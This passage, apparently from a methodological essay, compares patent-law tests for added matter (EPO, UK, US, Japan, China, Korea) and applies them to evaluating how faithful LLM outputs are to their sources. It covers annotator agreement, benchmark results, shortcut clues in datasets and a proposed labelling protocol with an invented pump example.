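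In G 1/26, the Enlarged Board is considering how many readings of a patent claim need support. Not all boards have waited for its answer. legaland.tech's *EPO’s Board of Appeal* includes T 705/25, a decision of 8 October 2026 about a Philip Morris patent. The Board read the claim together with the description and drawings, found only one interpretation, and decided that it added no new matter.

An evaluator can keep uncertainty about the evidence separate from the definition of support. The definition can stay strict while the evaluator decides how sure to be that a statement meets it. Let p be the probability that a statement is derivable from the source, a the harm of passing an unsupported statement, and b the harm of rejecting a supported one. Passing the statement has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × b. It is better to pass the statement if

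(1 − p) × a < p × b, which is the same as p > a ÷ (a + b).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the balance of probabilities. If passing an unsupported statement is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a supported one, the threshold is 0.95.

The value of p should come from labelled examples, because a judge's own confidence may be badly wrong. Suppose people check the statements that a judge marked "probably supported" and find that 80% of them were supported, so p is 0.80. For hotel summaries, an evaluator might consider accepting an unsupported statement twice as harmful as rejecting a supported one. The threshold is then about 0.67, and these statements pass. For medicine leaflets, the evaluator might consider it nine times as harmful, which raises the threshold to 0.90, and the same statements fail.

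The formula works only if p measures derivability, not truth. For the rechargeable battery, derivability is close to zero no matter how likely the addition is to be true.

The evaluator should fix the ratio before looking at any results, since it is tempting to resolve doubtful cases in favour of a preferred model. Publishing the number of doubtful statements also helps, because the error rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts them, as it did for GPT-5 in VeriGray.

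### The British and American tests

British courts use three steps that Mr Justice Aldous set out in *Bonzel v Intervention* (1991), a case about balloon catheters for widening arteries:

1. Find out what the application discloses to a skilled reader, explicitly and implicitly.
2. Do the same for the granted patent.
3. Compare the two, and decide whether the patent contains any relevant subject-matter that the application did not, whether through an addition or a deletion.

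The comparison is strict, and anything the application doesn't clearly and unambiguously disclose counts as added, so the test is very close to the gold standard. British courts can still reach more generous results because they distinguish what a claim covers from what it discloses. In *AP Racing v Alcon* (2014), an application about brake calipers described stiffening bands shaped like hockey sticks, while the granted patent claim referred to asymmetric bands. The Court of Appeal allowed this because the broader word covered other shapes but didn't disclose any of them to a skilled reader. An EPO Board could well have called the same change an intermediate generalisation.

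An evaluator who borrows the three steps should swap the first two, so as to read the output before the source.

American law forbids an applicant to add "new matter" to the description. For patent claims, the main test is the written description requirement, which says that the original application must show a skilled reader that the inventor already possessed the invention now claimed. In *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), the Federal Circuit, the US appeal court for patents, held that the document itself must show possession, so an inventor's private notebook is not enough.

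The US examiner has the initial burden of giving evidence or reasons why a skilled person would not recognise the invention in the original text. If the applicant hasn't identified any support for a new feature, the examiner can meet this burden by pointing that out and adding that none is apparent. The applicant then has to answer. An evaluator could similarly require an LLM judge to name the unsupported part of a statement before rejecting it, which would at least make unexplained rejections easier to find.

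American practice sometimes accepts a change from one specific method to a general one. The application in *In re Rasmussen* (1981) described one way of sticking one layer to another, and the applicant claimed doing so by any means. The court allowed the claim because a skilled reader would understand that the method didn't matter. In the European case about cellulose fibres, General Motors made a similar argument and lost, partly because its application suggested that natural fibres did matter.

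The United States has limits too. In *Gentry Gallery v. Berkline* (1998), the original application put the controls of a reclining sofa on a console between the seats, with no indication that they could go anywhere else. The Federal Circuit held that the application didn't support patent claims that left the location of the controls open.

### Japan, China and Korea

Until 2003, the Japan Patent Office had a rule much like the European one, which required content to be directly and unambiguously derivable from the original text. It then also began to accept content that was obvious from that text. In 2008, the Intellectual Property High Court set out the present test in a case about solder resist, a protective coating for circuit boards. Under this test, an amendment is allowable if it introduces no new technical matter beyond what a skilled person can derive from the application as a whole.

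*Japanese Gold Standard for Added Matter and Its Similarity with G2/21 (Plausibility)* (2025) calls the Japanese approach arguably one of the most generous among the major jurisdictions. It describes a scale from "photographic", where an amendment always needs literal support, to "impressionistic", where literal support plays no role, and puts Japan nearer the impressionistic end. It also compares the Japanese test with G 2/21, the EPO Enlarged Board's decision on when an applicant can rely on a technical effect to show that an invention isn't obvious. That decision requires the effect to be part of the original technical teaching and embodied by the same invention. The comparison is controversial from a European point of view, because the EPO treats that question as separate from added matter.

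China's Patent Law limits amendments to the scope of the original description and claims. Its examination guidelines include in that scope what the text states and what a reader can determine from it directly and unambiguously. Korea also starts with the original text, and accepts content that a skilled person would understand to be in it, given the common technical knowledge at the filing date.

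*Added Subject-Matter in the IP5 Countries* (Barker and Rodriguez, 2025) compares the five largest patent offices. It places China close to the EPO, and Japan and Korea closer to the United States, though less flexible than the United States. As a result, patent claims that the Japanese office has allowed may contain added matter under Chinese practice, and an applicant who uses the EPO's version of the claims in Korea may get narrower protection than necessary.

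### The same amendments in several offices

Barker and Rodriguez use letters to stand for features in an example of how the offices treat combinations. An application claims a device with A and B. Dependent patent claims add C, and then D and E together. The description also mentions A and B with G and H.

| Combination | United States | EPO, according to Barker and Rodriguez |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | May be allowable | Allowable |
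| A+B+C+D+E | May be allowable | Allowable |
| A+B+G+H | May be allowable | Allowable |
| A+B+C+D, without E | May be allowable | Not allowable |
| A+B+G, without H | May be allowable | Not allowable |
| A+B+D, without C or E | May be allowable | Not allowable |

An applicant can add one or more of the five optional features to A and B in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways. On this account, a US applicant may be able to claim all 31 combinations, while a European applicant can claim three.

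The European column is a fair warning to US attorneys, but it probably overstates how strict the law is. An applicant might be able to leave out E if a skilled reader would see that D works without it, as the breast-imaging and toilet-bowl decisions show. Barker and Rodriguez also attribute the difference to how each office defines the skilled person, but this explains only part of it. Even an unimaginative engineer can often see that G would work without H. The EPO disregards that insight unless the application conveys it, whereas a US examiner is more likely to accept it as evidence of what the inventor possessed.

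*In re Wertheim* (1976) concerned a process for making freeze-dried coffee from a concentrated extract. The original text gave the extract's solids content as 25% to 60%, with examples at 36% and 50%. The US court accepted a later patent claim to between 35% and 60%, but rejected "at least 35%", which had no upper limit and so went beyond the original range.

The other results in this table are inferences from each office's rules:

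| New range | United States | EPO | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% to 60% | Allowed | Depends on whether 36% is separable from the rest of its example | Allowed, because the original text gives both limits | Probably allowed |
| 35% to 60% | Allowed by the court | Refused, because 35% appears nowhere | Refused for the same reason | Doubtful, because examiners normally look for the new limit in the original |
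| At least 35% | Rejected by the court | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The EPO's lead alloy decision is the main reason to think the EPO might accept 36%. The Chinese result shows that a strict office isn't strict about everything, since China's guidelines on ranges are fairly easy to satisfy once both limits appear in the original text.

Suppose the coffee application is the source and a model writes that extracts with 35% to 60% solids are suitable. The source entails this statement because its suitable range is 25% to 60%, and a reader who follows the statement will stay within that range. The source doesn't entail "at least 35%", which would also allow an extract at 80%. In this case an entailment checker would reach the same result as the US court.

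The European refusal makes more sense if readers would learn something from the new limit. If the model writes that the extract "needs" 35% solids, for example, it has invented a threshold. Patent applicants often choose a limit to distinguish their invention from earlier ones, so its exact position matters to them. Most summaries don't use numbers this way, so an evaluator can usually accept a narrower range.

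The offices differ much less on plain additions. An applicant who adds wax to the rubber composition without support in the application will have trouble in all of them. They mostly disagree about recombining, extracting and generalising what is already in the text. An evaluator can therefore use the same rule for invented details everywhere and vary the strictness only for recombined, extracted or generalised content. The European standard is sensible for a contract or a dosing instruction, so every combination needs a source passage that links its parts. For a list of travel suggestions, it may be enough that a reader who knows the subject would recognise the combination as part of what the source offers.

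### Additions that contribute nothing technical

The EPO makes an exception to the gold standard for certain exclusions. An applicant may sometimes add an undisclosed disclaimer, which is a negative feature that removes something from a patent claim even though the application mentions neither the exclusion nor what it excludes.

Suppose an application claims a rust-proof coating with any metal salt. Someone else had already applied for a patent on the same coating with copper sulphate, but that application was still secret. The applicant may change the claim to "any metal salt except copper sulphate". The Enlarged Board allowed this kind of exclusion in G 1/03 because it serves a legal purpose and leaves the technical information unchanged.

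It allowed such disclaimers in two other situations. An applicant may exclude an accidental anticipation, which is an earlier disclosure so remote from the invention that a skilled person would never have considered it. An applicant may also exclude something that the law bars from patenting for non-technical reasons, for example by narrowing "mammals" to "non-human mammals".

The disclaimer must not remove more than necessary or become relevant to whether the invention is obvious or whether a reader can carry it out. If the applicant later argues that the coating works better without copper, the exclusion has become technical information and the exception no longer applies. In G 1/16, the Enlarged Board confirmed that undisclosed disclaimers must meet these conditions but not the gold standard. If the application does disclose the excluded item, what remains in the patent claim must meet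 the gold standard under G 2/10.

Model outputs contain additions with a similar role. A summary of a medicine leaflet might end with "This summary leaves out the section on storage" or "Ask a pharmacist if anything is unclear." Neither comes from the leaflet, but neither tells the reader anything new about the medicine. An evaluator could exempt such sentences on three conditions:

- The sentence is about the output or its use, and adds nothing about the source's subject.
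- It goes no further than its purpose requires. "Don't take this medicine without seeing a doctor" goes too far if the leaflet is for a medicine sold without prescription.
- No other statement relies on it. If a recipe summary begins "Perfect for a winter evening", the evaluator can ignore the phrase, but not if the model later advises serving the soup hot because it is a winter dish.

The evaluator should still check that a sentence about the output is accurate. If the summary includes the storage instructions, the note that it omits them is wrong, although it isn't added matter.

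### The trap and the word "intact"

The exception in G 1/93, for limiting features that make no technical contribution, is harder to apply. It helps patent owners in what lawyers call the "inescapable trap", where they can neither keep nor delete an undisclosed feature. They may lose the whole patent because of one word that an examiner accepted years earlier. The Enlarged Board gave an undisclosed inventive selection as a typical example of a feature that does contribute and so falls outside the exception.

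Few features seem to qualify. Just Patent Law's *T 0768/20* (2022) discusses a patent on printing with metallic ink over a cured layer. During examination, the applicant specified that the layer's surface was "intact" to distinguish the process from an earlier one. The owner later argued that the word changed nothing, since a surface in its original state is intact.

The Board disagreed. Without "intact", the patent claim also covered damaged layers, which make the printed product less reflective, so the word did contribute something technical. The application hadn't disclosed the feature either, so the objection succeeded. The Board also admitted some uncertainty about which features the G 1/93 exception was meant to cover, but thought that undisclosed disclaimers were the likely answer. In T 592/99, which xepc.eu summarises, a Board similarly refused to accept that the ingredient ranges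 defining a composition made no technical contribution.

Models often add small words like "intact" or "clean". If a source says to apply varnish to the surface, a summary may say to apply it to a clean surface. The added word narrows the source's instruction and implies that cleaning matters, even though it seems like harmless common sense. An evaluator shouldn't exempt an addition just because it makes a statement narrower.

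The trap has no real counterpart in model evaluation. A developer can delete "clean" and return to the source's wording without harming anyone, but a patent owner can't, because competitors may have relied on the narrower patent. Any European rule therefore has to harm either the owner or the competitors. Evaluators don't face that conflict, so they have little reason to tolerate an unsupported feature just because it has been there a long time.

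### Is European practice too literal?

Barker and Rodriguez write that the EPO interprets applications literally and has arguably become stricter over time. The practical complaint is that an inventor can lose protection for a real contribution because of how the application was worded. An attorney who lists G and H in one sentence, without adding "or either of them", may be unable to claim G alone, even if every engineer in the field would know that G works alone. This favours applicants who can pay for long applications full of fallback combinations, which are tedious to read.

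The usual defence of the strict European reading is that it gives legal certainty. In Barker and Rodriguez's example, a competitor trying to predict the eventual patent has to consider three narrower versions under that reading. Under the US reading there may be 31, and the competitor must guess which of them an examiner will accept. The applicant wrote the text and could have included the missing combinations, so it seems fair that the applicant bears the consequences of leaving them out.

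But this defence relies on certainty, which requires a predictable test, and the Boards disagree about lists, omitted features and the interpretation of patent claims. A competitor can be fairly sure that the EPO won't let an applicant add wax to the rubber composition, but will find it much harder to predict whether a Board will let the applicant separate D from E.

Readers of model output also need certainty, but they start from the later text and want to know what the original contains, whereas the competitor has the original application and wants to know what the later patent can contain. The competitor can compare the two documents once the patent appears. A reader of a summary may never open the source, since people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading it.

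This is an argument for being at least as strict as the EPO about additions that a reader might act on, since the reader is less likely to notice them. It doesn't justify the same strictness about every recombination. A patent can stop people who never read it from selling a product, so a small change in wording may affect a whole industry. But a travel summary that pairs a hotel's pool with its breakfast in a way the source didn't has very little effect.

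Strictness also does less harm to a developer than to a patent applicant, because the developer can ask the model to rewrite a sentence and check it again, while the applicant can't file a better description and keep the old date. But a model that learns to avoid every objection may copy the source almost word for word, and such a summary is of little use to someone who found the source hard to understand.

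How easily readers can check the source should therefore affect the setting. If an interface shows the supporting passage beside each statement, readers can see when a summary has joined two separate recommendations, so an evaluator can be more lenient about it. Readers can't see this in a spoken answer or in a summary forwarded without the original, so the European setting is safer there.

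## How consistently people and models apply these tests

Once an evaluator has decided how strict to be, the judges must apply that standard consistently, or a model's score will depend partly on who marked it. The direct way to measure consistency is to have several examiners judge the same amendments independently and count how often they agree. Ordinary patent files don't allow this. Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, note that at least three examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) consider each application, but they decide jointly, so the file normally shows one verdict.

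### What reversals on appeal can show

The share of appealed decisions that a Board overturns overstates how often examiners disagree, because the parties choose which cases to appeal. Suppose an office decides on 1,000 amendments. Any competent examiner would decide 940 of them the same way, and a second examiner would disagree with about half of the other 60 decisions, so the rate of disagreement is about 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If the losing parties appeal 40 of the doubtful decisions and 10 of the clear ones, and the Board overturns 20 of the doubtful ones and none of the clear ones, the reversal rate is 20 in 50, or 40%.

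Published case law is filtered in the same way. The Boards do disagree about lists and omitted features, but few applicants pay to appeal on a weak argument, such as that "the usual additives" disclosed wax. The decisions therefore help identify where the test is hard to apply, but they are a poor guide to how often examiners differ.

A reversal may not mean that the appeal board disagreed with the examiner, because an applicant can win on appeal with a fallback version that the examiner never saw. The outcome labels in *PILOT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of US patent appeal decisions, include "affirmed in part", "vacated" and "reversed with new ground of rejection", which means that the board rejected the examiner's reason but raised its own objection. Most appeals also involve several objections, so only the ruling on added matter should count.

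Reversal rates on appeal can miss wrongly accepted additions, because an applicant whose unsupported amendment is accepted has no reason to appeal, and only a competitor might challenge it later. These are the errors that matter most to someone who reads a summary without its source. An internal quality audit can catch them if auditors sample files at random, include accepted amendments, and decide before seeing the examiner's verdict. Evaluators of model output should also re-mark a random sample, since users rarely complain about unsupported additions they didn't notice.

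### Agreement among people

Three research groups have measured agreement among people with patent training, though on tasks that only resemble an added-matter check.

| Source | Judges | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Seven patent professionals, at least three per document | Check details that GPT-4o extracted from examiners' letters | Fleiss's kappa 0.751 |
| Yoo and Pan | Three certified patent professionals | Grade 146 patent descriptions written by a model | Krippendorff's alpha 0.764, intraclass correlation 0.81 |
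| *PatRe* | Three doctoral students in intellectual property | Grade 100 examiners' letters and 100 replies, all written by models | Pearson correlation 0.73 |

The first of these comes closest to a faithfulness check. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,143 US applications from 2015 to 2024 and the examiners' first rejection letters. GPT-4o extracted from each letter which patent claims the examiner had rejected, on what legal basis, and why. The professionals then compared its output with the letters for 100 applications, which contained 1,874 patent claims. They found errors in 7.5% of the patent claims, and nearly all the errors were a wrong legal basis.

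Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 if the judges agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. By the usual conventions, 0.751 is substantial agreement. Yet the reviewers disagreed about 32.55% of the patent claims. Presumably one dissenter among the three was enough to make a claim disputed, so two reviewers picked at random would disagree less often. If every disputed claim split two to one, they would differ on two thirds of the disputed claims, or about 22% of all claims. Lim and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the examiners' letters, which are often unclear about which document or legal provision an objection relies on. Judging whether a text unambiguously discloses a feature is harder than identifying what an examiner's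 letter contains, so agreement on added matter may well be lower.

The correlation in *PatRe* does not measure whether judges agree on which replies pass, because their scores can correlate perfectly even when they disagree on that. If one judge gives three replies 4, 6 and 8 points and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 6, the first judge passes two replies and the second passes one. The correlation also varied across the grading criteria and was 0.69 for clarity and 0.61 for accuracy.

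High average marks don't establish agreement either. In Jiang and colleagues' study of patent drafting, patent professionals gave GPT-5-mini's rewritten patents an average of 9.8 out of 10 for avoiding unsupported statements. To check that the ratings were stable, the researchers split the 100 examples into two random halves and found almost the same scores in both. This shows that the sample was fairly uniform, but the halves would also match if one professional had been strict throughout and another lenient.

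Annotators who judge faithfulness don't look clearly less consistent than the patent professionals. CogniBench's annotators agreed on about 96% of their labels, a figure apparently not corrected for chance, while FaithBench's split three ways on one plainly wrong sentence. The measures and tasks differ too much to rank the two groups, but these results give no reason to think that patent training or vocabulary alone will make annotators consistent.

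### How models score on patent examination

Most tests of models in this field concern novelty. They are relevant here because novelty and added matter share one concept of disclosure, so deciding whether an earlier document discloses a feature requires much of the same judgment as deciding whether an application supports it. Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) instead tested legal knowledge in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, using true-or-false statements from the pre-examination for European patent attorneys.

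The table sets each best result beside a score that requires no understanding of the task.

| Source and date | Task | Best result | Score without doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, 2025 | Pick the relevant paragraph from five | GPT-4o, 63.3 | 27.1, by random choice |
| Lim and colleagues, 2025 | Decide whether a patent claim is not new, obvious or allowable | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45.4 | 32.3, by random choice |
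| Khera and colleagues, 2025 | Mark legal statements true or false | OpenAI o1 (preview version), 82% | 54%, by always answering "false" |
| *PatRe*, May 2026 | Choose the examiner's decision | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52.8% | About 45%, by always allowing the application |
| Knappich and colleagues, July 2026 | Decide whether a patent claim is new | Qwen3.5-397B, 70.7% | 75.2%, by a classifier that never sees the earlier document |

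Nearly all these models are now old, and the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026. The newest results are from October 2026, when Hu and colleagues at the patent software company PatSnap tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and five other models. In one task, the model is given a patent claim and some documents, and has to list the technical features and match each to the evidence. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on matching, with an F1 of 55.1 out of 100.

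### Finding a passage and judging it

In PANORAMA, models were much better at finding the right paragraph than at deciding whether to allow or reject a patent claim. On that three-way decision, most of the 12 models scored below random choice or barely above it, and some gave nearly the same answer every time. GPT-4o mostly rejected claims as obvious when it answered directly, but mostly allowed them when it reasoned first.

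Knappich and colleagues looked at the same gap more closely, using 3,658 patent claims from European applications in computing and related fields, half of them new and half not. In a written opinion, the examiner had split each rejected claim into features and cited the passages of the earlier document that disclosed them. The researchers had models do the same and then decide whether the claim was new. One version of the smaller model, Qwen3-30B, was 61.6% accurate when given the examiner's citations and 61.5% accurate when it found the passages itself. Better retrieval would not have helped it, because its errors came from misjudging what the passages disclosed.

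Checking features one at a time made Qwen3.5-397B better at identifying which feature was new, raising its F1 from 44.7 to 59.7, but lowered its accuracy on the whole claim from 69.1% to 63.3%. It also changed how strict the models were, in opposite directions. The share of claims called new fell from 51% to 30% for Qwen3.5-397B but rose from 69% to 88% for Qwen3-30B. An evaluator who splits outputs into statements should therefore compare each judge's pass rates before and after the split.

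The newer models tested by Hu and colleagues had a similar weakness. In one software set-up, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 17.0 and 18.5 points lower on matching features to evidence than on identifying them. There were only 30 cases. Failed or unreadable answers scored zero, so some of the low scores elsewhere in that task reflect software failures more than poor judgment.

### The classifier that never read the source

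The 75.2% in the table came from BERT, a small language model from 2018, which Knappich and colleagues trained on the text of patent claims alone. Nobody can tell whether a claim is new without knowing what came before, so the classifier must have used other clues. The "new" examples were claims as granted, and the others were claims as first filed. Applicants narrow their claims between filing and grant, which leaves traces such as the words "wherein" and "characterized". The researchers had already removed the most obvious clues by matching the two groups for length and deleting the reference numerals that applicants add during examination.

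To find out whether the larger models relied on the same clues, they built a balanced adversarial test set of 278 claims that BERT had got wrong, so BERT scores zero on it. Qwen3.5-397B scored 67.5%, compared with 70.7% on the full test set. The margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The model evidently wasn't using BERT's clues, although it may have used other shortcuts.

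PANORAMA has the same problem. Knappich and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on its patent claims, again without the earlier documents, and it scored 41 on the three-way decision, higher than most of the language models that Lim and colleagues tested by prompting. Three small models rose to between 48 and 52 after training on PANORAMA's examples, but part of that gain may come from the wording of the claims.

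Faithfulness benchmarks can contain similar clues. If the unsupported sentences in a test set tend to be longer or contain more numbers, a detector can score well without using the source. An evaluator can check for this by running the detector without the source. If it still scores above chance, some of its score does not reflect whether the source supports the sentences.

### Models as examiners and as judges

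*PatRe* uses 480 US cases, containing 1,075 letters from examiners, to test models on writing either the examiner's letter or the applicant's reply. As examiners, the models tended to invent defects in applications that the real examiner had allowed. For §112, the section of US patent law that includes the written description requirement, they had a false-objection rate of 60.0% and missed 19.9% of the real objections.

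Faithfulness checks show the opposite pattern. LLM judges often pass unsupported text, and even VeriGray's best detector missed about three in ten unfaithful sentences. The tasks differ, but the role in the prompt probably matters too, because a model told to act as an examiner may object more readily. Asking for an examiner's strictness could reduce wrongly accepted statements but increase wrongly rejected ones, so an evaluator needs to measure both.

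*PatRe* grades replies with an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The judge's scores correlate at 0.68 with human graders' scores, but it scored some replies much higher than people did. It gave GPT-5-mini's replies an average of 9.2 out of 10, while human graders gave the sample they read an average of 6.9. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the averages were 8.4 and 5.1.

The judge's instructions also limit a reply that introduces new matter to 1 to 3 points out of 10 for support in the specification. This is sensible, but the judge can't apply an added-matter test without the original description, and it receives only the examiner's letter, the real reply and the model's reply. It can only guess from the real reply what the application supports. It may therefore pass an invented feature that sounds plausible, or fail a properly supported amendment because the real attorney chose a different one.

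Yoo and Pan do give their judge the source, the scientific paper behind each description. Their January 2026 experiment is the best evidence on how to prompt such a judge. The judge model, Qwen3-32B, plays the skilled person. Before giving any marks, it compares the technical content, then applies the legal requirements, then checks the document for consistency. Yoo and Pan then removed one part of the method at a time.

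| Version of the judge | Correlation with patent professionals |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.69 |
| Without the role of the skilled person | 0.62 |
| One overall mark instead of four separate ones | 0.47 |
| "Let's think step by step" in place of the legal stages | 0.43 |

Telling the judge to act as a skilled person helped a little, but giving it explicit legal stages, which specify what to compare and in what order, helped much more. In one example, the source describes a specific mathematical gating module and the patent description has only "a filtering unit". The judge flags the general term, which an entailment checker would probably accept. The technical fidelity score covers omissions as well as distortions, so it can't be used as a rate of added matter.

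The attorney examination results are limited evidence of how well models apply the added-matter test. Khera and colleagues used 480 statements from the 2012 to 2024 examination papers and set a professional standard of 90%, which no model reached. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 75%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 50%. For most models, they left out questions 11 to 20, which are the closest to an added-matter check because they require candidates to analyse patent claims against descriptions and earlier documents. The remaining questions test whether a model knows the rules, and a model can state the gold standard correctly but still apply it badly.

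The study found that a model's answers can change between runs. Llama 3.1 8B was given one question with four statements several times at a medium randomness setting, and it produced five different patterns of answers. At a lower setting, its answers were stable. This was one question and a small model, but an evaluator can easily check for the same problem by running a judge five times on the same statements and counting how many verdicts change. A judge whose verdicts change between runs can't agree reliably with anyone else, though a stable judge may repeat the same mistake.

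The software that runs a model can matter as much as the model. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol on 40 cases in which it had to reply to examiners' objections. It completed every case in both the Hermes and Codex agent programs, but it produced a usable reply in 22.5% of cases in Hermes and in none in Codex. An evaluator who reports a judge's accuracy should name the program and its version as well as the model.

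### File histories as labelled data

A large set of labelled added-matter decisions would make it easier to measure how well judges apply the test, but none of the datasets above separates these decisions out. PANORAMA contains 23,193 patent claims that examiners rejected under §112, but that section also covers unclear wording and descriptions that don't enable a reader to make the invention. Lim and colleagues left §112 out of their tests because its interpretation is complex and changes often. *PEDANTIC* (2025), a dataset of US rejections, covers unclear wording under §112(b) but not §112(a), which contains the written description requirement.

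The raw material is public, however. A file history, the patent office's record of an application, contains the original text, each amendment, the examiner's letters and the replies. A researcher could build labels from it as follows:

1. Compare each amended version with the application as filed and mark the changes.
2. Read the examiner's next letter. If it objects that a marked change adds matter, label the change "unsupported".
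3. If the office grants the patent with the change in it and nobody challenges it successfully, label the change "probably supported".
4. If a Board later rules on the change, replace the earlier label with the Board's.

The "probably" in step 3 is needed because an examiner who didn't mention a change may have overlooked it, or may have rejected the patent claim for another reason. Knappich and colleagues had the same problem with citations, since a passage that the examiner didn't cite may still disclose the feature. In PANORAMA, too, the examiners' reasons for rejecting patent claims are available, but their reasons for accepting them are not.

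The choice of files would introduce another bias. Knappich and colleagues kept only applications that eventually led to a patent, to exclude poor ones. For added matter, that filter would remove applications that the office refused because of an unsupported amendment, which are some of the clearest failures. Filtering also shrank their collection from about 132,000 granted applications to 3,163. About half dropped out because complete texts weren't available, and most of the rest because no opinion set out the first patent claim feature by feature.

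Shared wording would probably be the most troublesome clue. Attorneys often respond to an added-matter objection by returning to the language of the original application, so accepted amendments will tend to share more words with the source than rejected ones. A detector trained on such labels could learn to reward copying and penalise paraphrase, which would make it nearly useless for summaries. A researcher could check how well word overlap alone predicts the labels, then build a test set from the cases it gets wrong, as Knappich and colleagues did with BERT.

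Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Knappich and colleagues searched a large public training corpus for a phrase that most of the examiners' opinions contain and found 58 documents. Most were decisions of the Boards of Appeal, and none was an examiner's opinion. The Boards' rulings would be the most authoritative labels in such a dataset, but also the ones a model is most likely to have memorized, so recent rulings would be safer to test on.

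Even with clean labels, the dataset would consist of amendments that attorneys wrote in the hope of getting them accepted. It would therefore contain many borderline combinations and few outright fabrications, and a detector's error rate on it wouldn't carry over to model output.

Before relying on the labels, a researcher could have two patent attorneys separately judge a random sample of 200 of the amendments, without seeing what the office decided. Their rate of agreement would measure how consistently people apply the added-matter test itself, and the random sample would avoid the distortion from counting only appeals. If they agreed on 85%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

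## Running the evaluation: a protocol and a scored example

An evaluator can apply the patent tests to model output without a dataset of patent decisions. This protocol turns the tests into eight steps that a human annotator or an LLM judge can follow. Nobody appears to have tested it, so an evaluator should try it on a small sample first and expect to revise the instructions.

### The steps

1. Save a copy of the source, and describe the intended reader in a sentence or two. Otherwise, a later edit to the source or an annotator's own expertise could change the verdict.
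2. Read the whole output without the source. Then restate each sentence so that it stands alone, using only what the rest of the output supplies, and keep the original wording beside it. Don't split sentences further, because that can hide a bad combination. Set aside sentences with no factual content and inferences that the model marks as its own, and count them separately.
3. Copy out the source passages that support the statement. If there are none, leave the citation empty and continue.
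4. Cross out everything in the statement that the passages contain in the same or equivalent words. If the statement uses a broader term, such as "fastener" for "nail", cross that out too, because step 6 deals with it. Whatever is left is the remainder.
5. Test the remainder for necessity with the counter-reading procedure. List its premises, strike out outside knowledge that the reader lacks or doesn't need to understand the source, and write down any realistic situation in which the rest is true but the remainder is false.
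6. Put the statement back together and compare it with the whole source. Check that some passage joins the details that the statement joins, and that no passage restricts what the statement presents as unrestricted. If the statement uses a broader term, decide whether the reader would take it as permission for something the source doesn't mention.
7. Choose a label. If a statement has several faults, use the one that comes first in the table below.
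8. If the label is still in doubt, mark the statement "doubtful" and fail it, unless the evaluator set a different threshold before seeing any results.

An LLM judge should do step 2 in a separate call without the source, since an instruction to ignore the source may not be enough. The annotation prompt that Yin and colleagues used includes an instruction to resolve pronouns only from the preceding text, but one of the prompt's worked examples uses the source document to resolve "its".

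The same prompt has useful wording for step 5. It allows the judge to use "decoding" knowledge, which helps interpret the text (for example, knowing that WWII means World War II), but not "enrichment" knowledge, which adds a fact (for example, the chemical formula of iron(III) oxide).

The judge should write its answers to steps 3 to 6 before it chooses a label. Software can then reject a label that conflicts with those answers, such as "implicit" when the judge has recorded a counter-reading. Ding and colleagues' annotation tool similarly required annotators to record intermediate decisions, such as whether the document supported the sentence, and accepted only labels consistent with them.

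### The labels

| Label | When it applies | Strict result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The source rules the statement out. | Fail |
| Invented | Neither the source nor outside knowledge establishes the remainder. | Fail |
| Needs outside knowledge | The remainder is true, but it depends on a fact struck out in step 5. | Fail, with a separate count |
| Unsupported combination | The source contains all the details but doesn't join them. | Fail |
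| Dropped condition | The statement omits something that the reader would expect it to depend on. | Fail |
| Generalised | The statement extends to cases that the source doesn't cover. | Fail |
| Implicit | There is a remainder, but no realistic counter-reading. | Pass |
| Explicit | There is no remainder, and step 6 finds no fault. | Pass |

Separating "invented" from "needs outside knowledge" takes time because the annotator has to look things up. Both labels count as failures, so an evaluator who only needs a score can merge them. Keeping them apart helps show why a model fails, because a model that adds true background facts needs a different correction from one that makes things up.

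Eight labels may already be close to the practical limit. Yin and colleagues defined 14 types of error but found it hard to train an eight-billion-parameter model to tell them all apart, so they grouped the types under seven principles. Specific details that the source didn't support were the most common error across their test sets, at 30.4% of the total. Changed or missing qualifiers were the hardest to detect, and even the best verifier's accuracy on them barely reached 45%, so it makes sense to check a judge's work on dropped conditions first.

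### Ten answers about a pump

This example is an invented illustration. The source is a short data sheet:

> The pump has an aluminium housing and a silicone gasket. In a test, it ran for 500 hours at 60 °C without leaking. The housing may also be steel or plastic, and the gasket may also be rubber.

Ten customers each ask a shop's chatbot a question about the pump and get a one-sentence answer. The intended reader is a customer choosing a pump, who knows what housings and gaskets do but has no training in materials.

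The entailment column treats each answer as a report, and the decomposition column gives the number of supported statements out of the total.

| | Answer | Entailment | Decomposition | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pump has an aluminium housing. | Pass | 1/1 | Explicit |
| 2 | The pump stayed leak-free for 500 hours at 60 °C. | Pass | 2/2 | Explicit |
| 3 | At 60 °C, the pump ran for over 20 days. | Pass | 2/2 | Implicit |
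| 4 | The other version has a steel housing with a rubber gasket. | Fail | 2/2 | Unsupported combination |
| 5 | The pump ran for 500 hours without leaking. | Pass | 2/2 | Dropped condition |
| 6 | Any elastic gasket works. | Fail | 0/1 | Generalised |
| 7 | The housing can be metal or plastic. | Pass | 2/2 | Generalised |
| 8 | The manufacturer chose silicone for its heat resistance. | Fail | 1/2 | Invented |
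| 9 | The aluminium housing is lighter than a steel one of the same dimensions. | Fail | 0/1 | Needs outside knowledge |
| 10 | The pump ran for 500 hours at 80 °C. | Fail | 1/2 | Contradicted |

The scores are:

| Method | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 5 of 10 answers | 0.50 |
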